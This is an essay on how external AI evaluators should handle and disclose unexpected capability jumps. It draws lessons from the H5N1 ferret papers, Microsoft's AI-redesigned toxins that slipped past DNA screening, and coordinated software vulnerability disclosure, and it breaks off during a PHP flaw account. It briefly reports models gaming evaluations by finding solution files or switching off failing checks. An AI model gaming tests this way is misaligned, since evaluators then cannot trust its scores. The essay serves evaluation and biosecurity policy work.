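# What outside evaluators should disclose when they find a sudden jump in AI capabilities

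## What an outside evaluator can find, and whom it can tell

Companies that build the most capable AI models often let outside organisations test them before release. These evaluators look mainly for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and they often work under confidentiality agreements. When an unreleased model scores far higher than an evaluator expected from earlier models' results, the evaluator must decide what to publish, what to withhold, how long to wait and whom to tell first. It must make these decisions early, while the developer still controls access to the model and before anyone can be sure that the score is right.

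METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, described its side of such agreements in February 2026. When a developer lends it an unreleased model, METR gives the model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see what the model writes. METR tells staff not to confirm even that it lacks access to a model, because enough denials would reveal by elimination which models it has. It also warns them against using public prediction markets on subjects where they may have inside knowledge, and asks them to avoid remarks outside official statements such as "No lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task". A researcher who has just watched a model do that task can tell very few people, and cannot tell most of METR's staff.

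### Who tests, and on whose terms

METR belongs to a small group of nonprofits that includes Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks. Governments also run institutes, and nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of them, founded in November 2024 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises third parties on running automated tests. Other evaluators own a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and score each new model on it. Consultancies have started to enter the field too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture alongside METR and SecureBio. These differences affect whom an evaluator can warn. Staff at a government institute have colleagues who can receive classified information,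 while a benchmark's owner may have no one to contact except the developer and the press.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and the ability to train the model further on chosen examples. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine all of the model's internal workings.

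How long evaluators have with a model matters as much as how deeply they can access it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a standard METR measurement takes at least one to two weeks, including about 1,000 runs, frequent restarts and a human check of runs in which the model may have cheated. An evaluator with a week could see a surprising result and lose access to the model before confirming it. Charnock and colleagues suggest grey-box access for releases with significant capability jumps and white-box access for step changes, but nobody knows which kind to grant until someone has found the jump.

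Companies have mostly granted access voluntarily, so they could attach conditions. METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements. It later explained that it had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and asked people not to call those pilots audits. Terms have since loosened, but unevenly. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's reasoning under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

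A developer can influence an evaluator without having a veto over what it publishes. Donations fund METR, but the companies it assesses supply the models and the computing credit to run them, and an evaluator that publishes something unwelcome may worry that it won't be invited to test the next model. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement expertise. These all help a developer assess its own risks, and an agreement drafted for that purpose may not allow the evaluator to warn anyone else.

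### When a high score is a jump

A capability jump is a rise in what models can do that is clearly larger than the earlier trend predicted. To apply the definition, an evaluator needs a trend and an estimate of error. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Through 2026 METR ran each model on some 230 tasks whose human completion times it had measured or estimated, and fitted a curve on which the chance of success at a task of length *t* is

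1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On that trend, a model with twice the expected horizon has arrived 3.6 months early, and one with four times the expected horizon is about seven months early.

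It is hard to tell whether the model is really ahead of the trend, because the measurement error is large. In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that interval covers about a year of ordinary progress. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

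METR's time horizon trend is much more robust than the individual horizons it is based on. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So an evaluator can have a fairly good idea of what to expect from the next model but still measure its horizon inaccurately.

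Even a well-measured rise may come from better elicitation rather than a better model. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, computing budget and further training that an evaluator uses to bring out the best a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

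Repeated tries alone can raise a model's score considerably. A model that solves a task on 5% of independent tries will solve it at least once in 20 tries 64% of the time. An evaluator can check whether the new set-up contributed to a jump by running an older model with it. If the older model's score also rises, the finding is in one respect worse, because people may already be using a model with the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart stress that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, so some apparent jumps will be old abilities that earlier evaluators missed.

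Test questions can also leak into training data, and a model may then recall answers it was supposed to work out. About 15% of METR's tasks were public, and in March METR (2026) recalculated its results without them. Most horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from five research-engineering tasks. The previous model had never succeeded on one of them, and Opus 4.6 always did. Leakage would produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and Opus 4.6 did particularly well on other problems of the same type. METR's analyst suspected that the drop merely showed how far a handful of tasks can move the result.

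A high score can also be luck. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better. An evaluator who runs many tests on many models will also get a few extreme results by chance. Repeating the same questions reduces only part of this error, since the questions are a sample. New questions provide stronger evidence, and so does reading the transcripts, because models sometimes score well by finding a solution file or switching off a failing check.

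### The parts of a finding and the people who might hear them

If the score holds up under those checks, an evaluator can release some parts of the finding and withhold others.

| Layer | What a reader can do with it | What it may give away |
|---|---|---|
| That a jump occurred | Start preparing, and put questions to the developer | That the feat is possible |
| Its size | Judge how urgent the matter is | How far ahead the developer has got |
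| Its domain | Work out which defenders need to act | Where an attacker should look |
| The elicitation method | Reproduce and check the result | A recipe for getting the same from other models |
| The test items | Judge whether the test measures what it should | Hazardous answers, and the future use of the test |
| The transcripts | See how the model succeeded, and spot cheating | Working steps, and often the test items as well |

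METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 is a mild example of an evaluator knowing more than it published. METR's Lucas Sato listed what the published version left out: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. None of the omissions affected METR's conclusions.

The layers are not fully separate, because a well-informed reader might guess the developer from the domain and the date. If an evaluator published promptly except when it had found something alarming, readers could also infer an alarming finding from any delay. METR avoids some of this problem by applying the same rule to every time-horizon estimate. It publishes once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate.

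Test questions can leak before anything is published. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that an evaluator who accesses a model through the developer's servers has to send its questions there. They say this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" part of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark and never on its fully hidden part.

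The AAIMES Network recommends three levels of detail for different audiences. Developers may need everything, including the weaknesses evaluators found, because they can repair the model or postpone its release. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive sensitive material under controls. The public should get enough detail to understand the result, without information that would help someone misuse the model.

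Two other audiences don't fit neatly into these grades. Defenders, such as people who maintain widely used software or screen orders for synthetic DNA, need to know the domain and sometimes the method, but there are too many of them to vet individually. Rival developers may have models with the same undiscovered ability, which is a good reason to tell them, but they also stand to profit from what they learn. Publication reaches all of these groups at once, including attackers, and can't be reversed.

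### Reasons to warn and reasons to hold back

The most obvious reason to warn people is that they can then prepare. In January 2025 METR gave the example of software that makes photorealistic pictures of any scene. People who know it exists can be suspicious of images that might otherwise fool them. METR also argued that the public has a stake in a powerful model well before its release, because thieves could steal it or the developer's staff could misuse it internally.

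A second argument concerns accountability. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to plans that have outside evaluators only verify developers' safety claims. She thinks the science of losing control of AI is too young for that, and that nobody can build safety standards from judgments whose grounds are hidden. If she is right, a trusted body's announcement that it has found a jump, made without the evidence, is worth much less than the evidence itself.

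Publication also lets outsiders catch mistakes. ErnestScribbler could rework METR's trend because METR publishes its code and data, but could not test for one possible bias without more data. Developers' judgments need the same scrutiny. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

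But the warning itself could do harm. In his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information, and he sorted such hazards partly by the form in which the information is transmitted.

A *data hazard* is information whose specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. The equivalent in AI evaluation is a test set, because evaluators checking whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks may have to write detailed questions and correct answers about how to make the weapons or carry out the attacks. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to describe how they built such a set but share its contents only with vetted recipients.

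An *idea hazard* is a general idea that a capable reader could use to cause harm, even without the details. For example, someone who learned only that better tools had raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a hacking test from 5% to 100% would know what to try next. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has recorded evaluators' concern about this tension between being open about methods and limiting the spread of worrying capabilities. It concluded that what evaluators should share "remains an open question".

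An *attention hazard* is the risk of causing harm by drawing attention to facts that may already be available. For example, a public statement that a particular company has an unusually good hacking model would show thieves which company to target. METR conceded in its 2025 post that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection.

Partial disclosure can work because these hazards lie in different layers of a finding. Data hazards lie mostly in the test items and transcripts, which an evaluator can withhold without weakening a public warning much. Idea hazards lie mostly in the elicitation method, which is harder to withhold because other researchers then cannot check the result. An attention hazard can come from the bare fact of the jump and its domain. Redacting those would remove the warning itself, so the evaluator can only delay or tell fewer people. METR compared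 this to software flaws, where responsible disclosure does not mean announcing a flaw on the day someone finds it. During a delay, however, the evaluator must guard what it has not published. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive.

The last worry is that news of a jump might push rival developers to race to catch up by spending more or testing less. Anthropic cited a similar danger when it redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the material "could accelerate other AI developers".

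## Dangerous biology: the H5N1 papers of 2011–12 and tiered access in 2025

More than a decade before AI evaluators, virologists had to decide how much of a dangerous finding to publish. In the autumn of 2011, *Science* and *Nature* were each reviewing a paper on making the bird flu virus H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 had by then killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed between people, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily. The papers suggested that it could, which was an important warning. They were also a data hazard, because they contained much of what a skilled reader would need to repeat the work.

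### Two flu experiments and a review board

Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered H5N1 until it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin combined a surface protein from H5N1 with genes from an H1N1 virus. The hybrid also spread between ferrets but killed none, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, a report by CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both projects.

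Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* wrote about it the same month. Tiki-Toki's *H5N1*, an anonymous online timeline whose dates are only a rough guide, puts both articles before Fouchier informed NIH and the Dutch government.

NIH then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the two manuscripts. This independent committee advises the US government on research that others could misuse, but its recommendations do not bind journals. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general findings and leave out the methods and other details that would let someone recreate the viruses.

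In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days while scientists and governments discussed what to do, but the moratorium lasted a year. It applied only to new work, so it did not settle what should happen to the two finished papers.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought a small group, mostly flu specialists and health officials, to Geneva that February. The researchers presented unpublished data and cleared up several misunderstandings. The group concluded that publishing both papers in full after a delay would do more for public health than quickly publishing shortened versions.

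The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, new field data on the virus and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's once his team made some scientific clarifications. The US health secretary accepted this advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

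### Why the board reversed its advice

The board's general rule favoured open publication, except when someone could directly misuse the information to cause serious harm in the near term, or when the risks were so large that no benefit could justify them. To apply the rule, members had to know what the viruses could do, and their information about this had changed. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reported that Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses had not been lethal to the ferrets.

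The 12 members in the majority concluded that neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, but the six in the minority concluded that Fouchier's did. They thought his modified viruses looked as dangerous as the parent strain, and called the data "immediately and directly enabling". All 18 specialists had the complete paper, could question its author and had heard a classified briefing, yet they still disagreed about what a hostile reader could do with it. An external evaluator with a week's access to a model will often have less information than they did.

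The board had also come to see more benefit in publishing. Kawaoka thought his team had persuaded members by explaining that circulating H5N1 viruses needed very few mutations to spread as his had, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. He had an interest in that explanation, but the board gave similar reasons, saying that new field data had made knowledge of the specific mutations more useful to surveillance teams.

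If the majority was right, the December advice was based partly on an overestimate of how dangerous the viruses were. Some of the early press coverage had focused on how easily someone could engineer a pandemic. Evaluators can make a similar mistake if they decide what to withhold before checking what a model actually did.

### Why partial publication failed

The plan to publish without methods depended on a system for giving the missing details to the health officials and researchers who needed them, and nobody had one. The editors of *Science* said in December 2011 that their response would depend heavily on the US government producing a written plan for such a system. The government still had no plan by the end of March 2012, and NSABB was urging it to develop one quickly.

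Many of the obstacles were legal. US export controls, for example, exempt basic research that scientists intend to publish openly, but a paper could lose that exemption if its authors agreed to withhold their methods. Sending the details to a flu laboratory abroad might then require a licence. The Dutch government decided that Fouchier needed an export licence even to submit his revised manuscript to *Science*, and granted him one in April 2012.

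Choosing the recipients would have been just as awkward. The details of the mutations were most useful to the many people, spread across many places, who were monitoring H5N1 in countries where it circulated in poultry. Each extra laboratory that received the details would have made a leak more likely. But the board worried that if laboratories were left out, other countries would think the United States was withholding useful health information from them and would cooperate less on flu.

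Redaction also came too late to contain the idea hazard. Anyone following the news had known since September that H5N1 could spread between ferrets, and the board noted that both teams had used well-known techniques. Withholding the methods would have slowed people who needed exact instructions, but scientists in capable laboratories already knew the attempt was worth making.

The board still thought some findings should not be published in full. It told Fouchier to leave out any further information that would help someone build a virus both highly lethal and airborne. It also expected other findings "in the very near future" that should go only to selected researchers and health officials.

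### Surveillance, misuse and accidents

Supporters of publication expected three benefits. Laboratories that sequence viruses from birds, pigs and people could look for the dangerous mutations. Health agencies could use them when choosing vaccine strains and deciding how much vaccine to stockpile. And countries would keep sharing samples and data if they could see that others were doing the same.

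The board's minority doubted that the first two benefits would arrive soon. Viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, so a watch list based on the ferret experiments could distract people from more important mutations. Surveillance was also too slow to detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread. In the minority's view, publication was immediately dangerous, while its benefits depended on work that other people had yet to do.

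Some scientists worried more about accidents than about terrorists. Publishing a method encourages other laboratories to repeat and extend the work, and each one that does adds some chance that a virus escapes. The board found that Fouchier and Kawaoka had worked under rigorous safety conditions. But it expected laboratories around the world to consider similar experiments, and said that viruses with greatly altered properties might need stricter precautions.

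Later events have only partly supported each side. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled an inventory of genetic changes in H5N1 for surveillance laboratories to check samples against, roughly as supporters had hoped. But the minority's objection still stands, since a laboratory may recognise a mutation too late. Nobody is publicly known to have used either paper to make a weapon, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe, because such attacks would be very rare anyway.

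The evidence on accidents is clearer. In 2014 the CDC disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and that one of its flu laboratories had accidentally contaminated a mild poultry virus with H5N1 and shipped it to another government laboratory. Neither accident was related to the ferret papers, but both showed that well-equipped laboratories make serious mistakes. Restricting publication can reduce that risk only indirectly, by limiting how many people take up the work.

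### From reviewing papers to reviewing experiments

Since 2012, US policy has mostly concerned which experiments the government will fund, more than what scientists may publish. In October 2014, a few months after the CDC accidents came to light, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Such experiments are a form of gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. In 2016 the board advised that only a small part of this research was risky enough to need more oversight.

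The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review of proposals that could reasonably be expected to create enhanced pandemic pathogens. One criterion was whether the researchers were likely to communicate their results responsibly, so officials would consider publication before anyone had run the experiment. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research and to replace the 2024 policy.

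The White House science office approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (ASPR, 2026), a notice from the health department's preparedness office. Earlier rules covered a limited list of pathogens. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the new rules are based instead on the possible consequences of the research.

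The new policy prohibits federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including work that could make a pathogen more transmissible, so US grants could probably no longer pay for either ferret study. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the controversy, says that institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years. It also says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay on hold, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long argued for stricter controls, but he thinks the wording is so vague that the policy could prove too lax or too strict.

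According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, implementation was due in mid-November 2026 and privately funded research was exempt for the time being. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the bans would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks.

Biology that uses AI can still receive federal money. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that an interagency group would monitor such work, including studies done entirely on computers. One such study had already exposed a weakness in the screening of DNA orders, and its researchers followed a very different process to publish it.

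### A flaw in DNA screening, fixed in private

In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a workshop on AI and biological security. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that DNA manufacturers would no longer recognise it. These companies compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Screening matters because a harmful design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it.

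Wittmann generated thousands of versions of the poison ricin, and nearly all of them passed screening. Jake Beal's team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs. When Beal tested it on 10,000 altered versions of a toxin, it caught almost none, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

Horvitz and Wittmann wrote up the result that month but did not publish it. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised them against distributing the paper. They showed it to a few trusted contacts, some in government. A White House biosecurity official called the result the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a software term for a flaw that defenders don't know about and so have had no time to fix.

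Microsoft also approached two large DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and later worked with the makers of four screening programs. They organised the effort like an emergency response to a software flaw, telling defenders before the public. Software researchers often set a disclosure deadline as well. According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team instead waited to publish until companies had widely adopted the fix.

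In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that all the major screening systems had a first patch within a week or two. But a program that can recognise altered ricin may still miss other altered proteins, so the team extended the test to 72 proteins: 62 toxins and ten proteins from viruses. The software makers then used this larger set to improve their programs.

The confidential work lasted ten months. Around July 2024 the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body with more than 40 members, about the flaw and the updated software. A less detailed preprint followed in December 2024, and *Science* published the full study, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, on 2 October 2025.

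The team's work, called the Paraphrase Project, greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to keep their original function. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reported that about 3% still got through after the patches. The team never made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the AI tools it tested may not be good enough to change a protein so that it escapes the patched programs but keeps its function.

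The fix may not last. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave the patched programs a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two programs did well unchanged, and the other two improved after upgrades. They still expect this kind of screening to become less effective as AI design tools improve. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience would like someone to repeat the original study every six months. Screening also protects people only where companies do it. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the latest US screening rules cover only federally funded science.

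### Deciding what to print

The team patched the screening programs in about two weeks but spent 18 months to two years deciding what to publish. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who gave contradictory advice. Some thought nobody should ever share such information because an engineered pandemic could be so catastrophic, while others thought nobody could build defences without it.

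The authors decided to leave out the most sensitive details and explain why. *Science*'s reviewers asked for some of them anyway, and The Tech reports that the journal rejected the first submission because readers could not have reproduced the study. The paper was then in much the same position as the H5N1 manuscripts in December 2011, because its reviewers needed details that the authors could not safely supply.

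This time the authors set up the missing system themselves, by arranging for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva nonprofit, to hold the sensitive material and decide who could see it. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Before receiving anything, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

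IBBIS holds the material in three tiers. The lowest contains the redesigned protein sequences. The middle tier also shows which sequences the screening programs caught, which would help an attacker choose among them. The highest contains the software that produced the sequences. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, said that the group sorted the data by asking whether making each item public would change the risk at all, given what people could already do with open-source tools. This test gave reasons to publish some information as well as to withhold some, and the *Science* paper included a lot that the preprint had left out.

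IBBIS tries to make access fairly easy for people with a recognisable institution and a clear reason. It sends applicants it turns down a list of reasons, and they can reply. The agreement allows IBBIS to release material once the danger has passed, and sets out how to transfer it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided an endowment to pay for the system indefinitely. The company says this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

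Most of what is known about the arrangement comes from the people who designed it, and they don't claim it gives strong protection. A skilled person could rebuild the software from public tools. Alexanian said only that having the finished version might help an attacker. The benefit to readers seems clearer. She found that people who had read several vague warnings about AI and biology considered this paper much more convincing because it contained data. That supports Cotra's argument that outsiders need to see the evidence behind a safety judgment.

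Microsoft also had several advantages that the flu researchers lacked. It kept the result out of the press until the fix was in place. Only a few software makers and several dozen companies could act on the details, and many of them already worked together on screening. Those companies could install a patch, but there was no equivalent fix to protect the world's poultry farms or people from a new flu. Having a nonprofit in Geneva control access may also look less like one country keeping information for itself.

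A jump in an AI model's abilities could resemble either case. If the model has become good at getting past a particular defence, the people who maintain that defence may be able to repair it in private, as the screening companies did. If it has become better at biology in general, there may be no single group to warn and no patch to install. Keeping the details private would then let fewer people prepare, and an evaluator would need another reason to wait.

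### What an evaluator can settle before testing

The H5N1 review came too late to change much. NIH had paid for the work, the laboratories had the viruses, journalists had described the result and two journals had the manuscripts. NSABB could recommend different wording, but it could not reconsider the experiments. It said that researchers and officials should deal with such problems early in a project.

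For an external evaluator, the equivalent early stage is the agreement with the developer. Before testing starts, the two can settle which officials and defenders the evaluator may contact, what it may tell them and who can approve a public statement. The evaluator can also sort its questions and expected answers into tiers, take legal advice on sending them abroad, and find an organisation willing to store the sensitive ones. Microsoft's team was able to work out much of this after it had its result, because the patches were already protecting people while it argued about the paper. An evaluator with a few weeks before a model's release has no such protection in place.

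Early planning also lets an evaluator avoid creating some hazards. Fouchier and Kawaoka had to make the viruses to learn whether they would spread, but an evaluator testing an AI model can often stop before the model produces something dangerous. If experts can tell from a model's answers to separate questions that it would help someone make a weapon, the evaluator doesn't need to have it write complete instructions, and there will be no transcript of them to protect.

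## Software vulnerabilities: private notice with a deadline

The software researchers whose methods Microsoft's team borrowed have argued for decades about how long to keep a dangerous discovery private. Most now practise coordinated disclosure, which means privately telling those who can fix or prepare for a problem before telling the public. Many also set a disclosure deadline, a date on which they will publish whether or not anyone has fixed the problem. Microsoft's team managed without a deadline, but an external evaluator who finds a capability jump may need one, because a developer could otherwise delay an awkward announcement indefinitely.

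### From a private report to a public patch

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something its makers never intended, such as run commands on someone else's server. The person who finds one writes a report, often with a small program that proves the flaw is real, and sends it to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteer project that maintains the software. The vendor reproduces the problem, writes a patch and checks that it doesn't break anything else. It then releases the patch with an advisory that lists the vulnerable versions and the flaw's severity. Users remain vulnerable until they install the patch. The flaw also gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE, so that everyone can refer to it the same way.

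Finders sometimes need a coordinator, for example when a vendor doesn't answer or when dozens of companies have built the faulty code into their own products. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff first try to verify a report, and they may turn down a valid one because the flaw is minor or they are short of time. If they take the case, they try to contact the vendor and plan to publish 45 days after the first attempt, even if the vendor doesn't reply. They can agree on a different date with the finder.

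### Between secrecy and full publication

In the 1990s CERT/CC usually kept quiet about a flaw until the vendor had a patch. Many researchers thought this let vendors leave flaws unfixed indefinitely, so they posted the details on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Full disclosure, as they called it, pressured vendors and let users protect themselves, but attackers could read the same lists.

In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) offered Bugtraq's readers a compromise. It promised to publish every flaw 45 days after receiving it, with or without a patch. It kept the right to publish earlier or later in special cases, such as when attackers were already using a flaw or when a fix required changes to an established standard. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the same 45-day period and exceptions.

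The argument continued after the compromise. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Government Technology that waiting helped attackers, "because the bad guys don't need 45 days", but he conceded that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both sides. Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq, attributed the change to younger programmers on CERT/CC's staff who had grown up with full disclosure.

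### How vendors and attackers respond

Later research supported both sides. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after disclosure. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster. Finders did not choose at random which flaws to publish, so some of the difference may reflect the kinds of flaw they chose.

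Attackers respond to publicity too. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on flaws that finders published in full with attacks on flaws they disclosed through more limited channels. Full publication led to earlier first attacks and spread attacks to more of the possible targets. The effect was larger when many flaws came out at once and defenders were busy, but the total volume of attacks hardly changed. If that result holds generally, delaying full publication mostly postpones attacks, and the value of the delay depends on how much defenders get done in the meantime.

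A deadline is meant to put pressure on the vendor before attackers learn anything about the flaw. The best evidence that it works comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software and has long given vendors 90 days to fix them. By the team's own count, vendors resolved 1,434 of its reports between February 2015 and July 2019, and missed the deadline on only 36, even with a possible 14-day extension. By its later figures, the average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. Without a comparison group, however, it is unclear how much the deadline contributed, because Project Zero's reports are unusually thorough and vendors might have become faster anyway.

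### Announcing a flaw before explaining it

From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero followed a policy known as "90+30". It told vendors in its standard notice that a flaw would become public after 90 days if there was still no fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor released a fix in time, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix, so that users could install it first. A flaw fixed on day 50 would therefore become public on day 80.

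In July 2025 Google Project Zero added an early announcement. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline would expire, but not a description of the flaw. The public list of these notices, *Reporting Transparency*, includes for example a flaw in Apple's "macOS Frameworks" that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

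Willis (2025) announced the trial for Project Zero and explained that a patch often has to pass through several companies. A chip maker may fix its driver and send the new code to a phone maker, but the phone's owner stays at risk until the phone maker releases the fix and the owner installs it. An early notice lets the companies further down the chain ask about the coming patch.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier liked the extra pressure on vendors but worried that a notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. An evaluator funded or owned by a rival developer would face the same suspicion.

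The trial's approach is attractive for AI evaluation because it discloses that a flaw has been reported but delays the technical details. An evaluator could announce that it had reported a significant result to a named developer, and give the date of its full report. But attackers learn little from a notice about macOS, because everyone already assumes it contains undiscovered flaws. They may learn a lot from even a vague notice about an AI capability that nobody yet knew existed.

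### The PHP emergency of October 2026

A flaw in PHP tested how long the software world can now keep such a secret. PHP is a programming language that runs more than 70% of websites by some estimates (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). In 2024 a developer working for the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the language, noticed that something could go wrong when a request used up its allotted memory. The security team suspected an attacker might exploit this, but nobody found a way.

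Every possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The team worked by consensus, could not agree, and let the work stall repeatedly. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) called the delay "a structural failure". PHP's own people had found the problem, so no outsider had set a deadline for fixing it.

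The stalemate ended on 11 August 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, showed that an attacker could use the flaw to run commands on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security firm Wiz reported another way to attack it on 24 August. Fixing it became the Foundation's top priority, and the fix eventually changed 390 files. Nearly 100 vendors received confidential notice to give them time to prepare updates, and publication was planned for 22 October.

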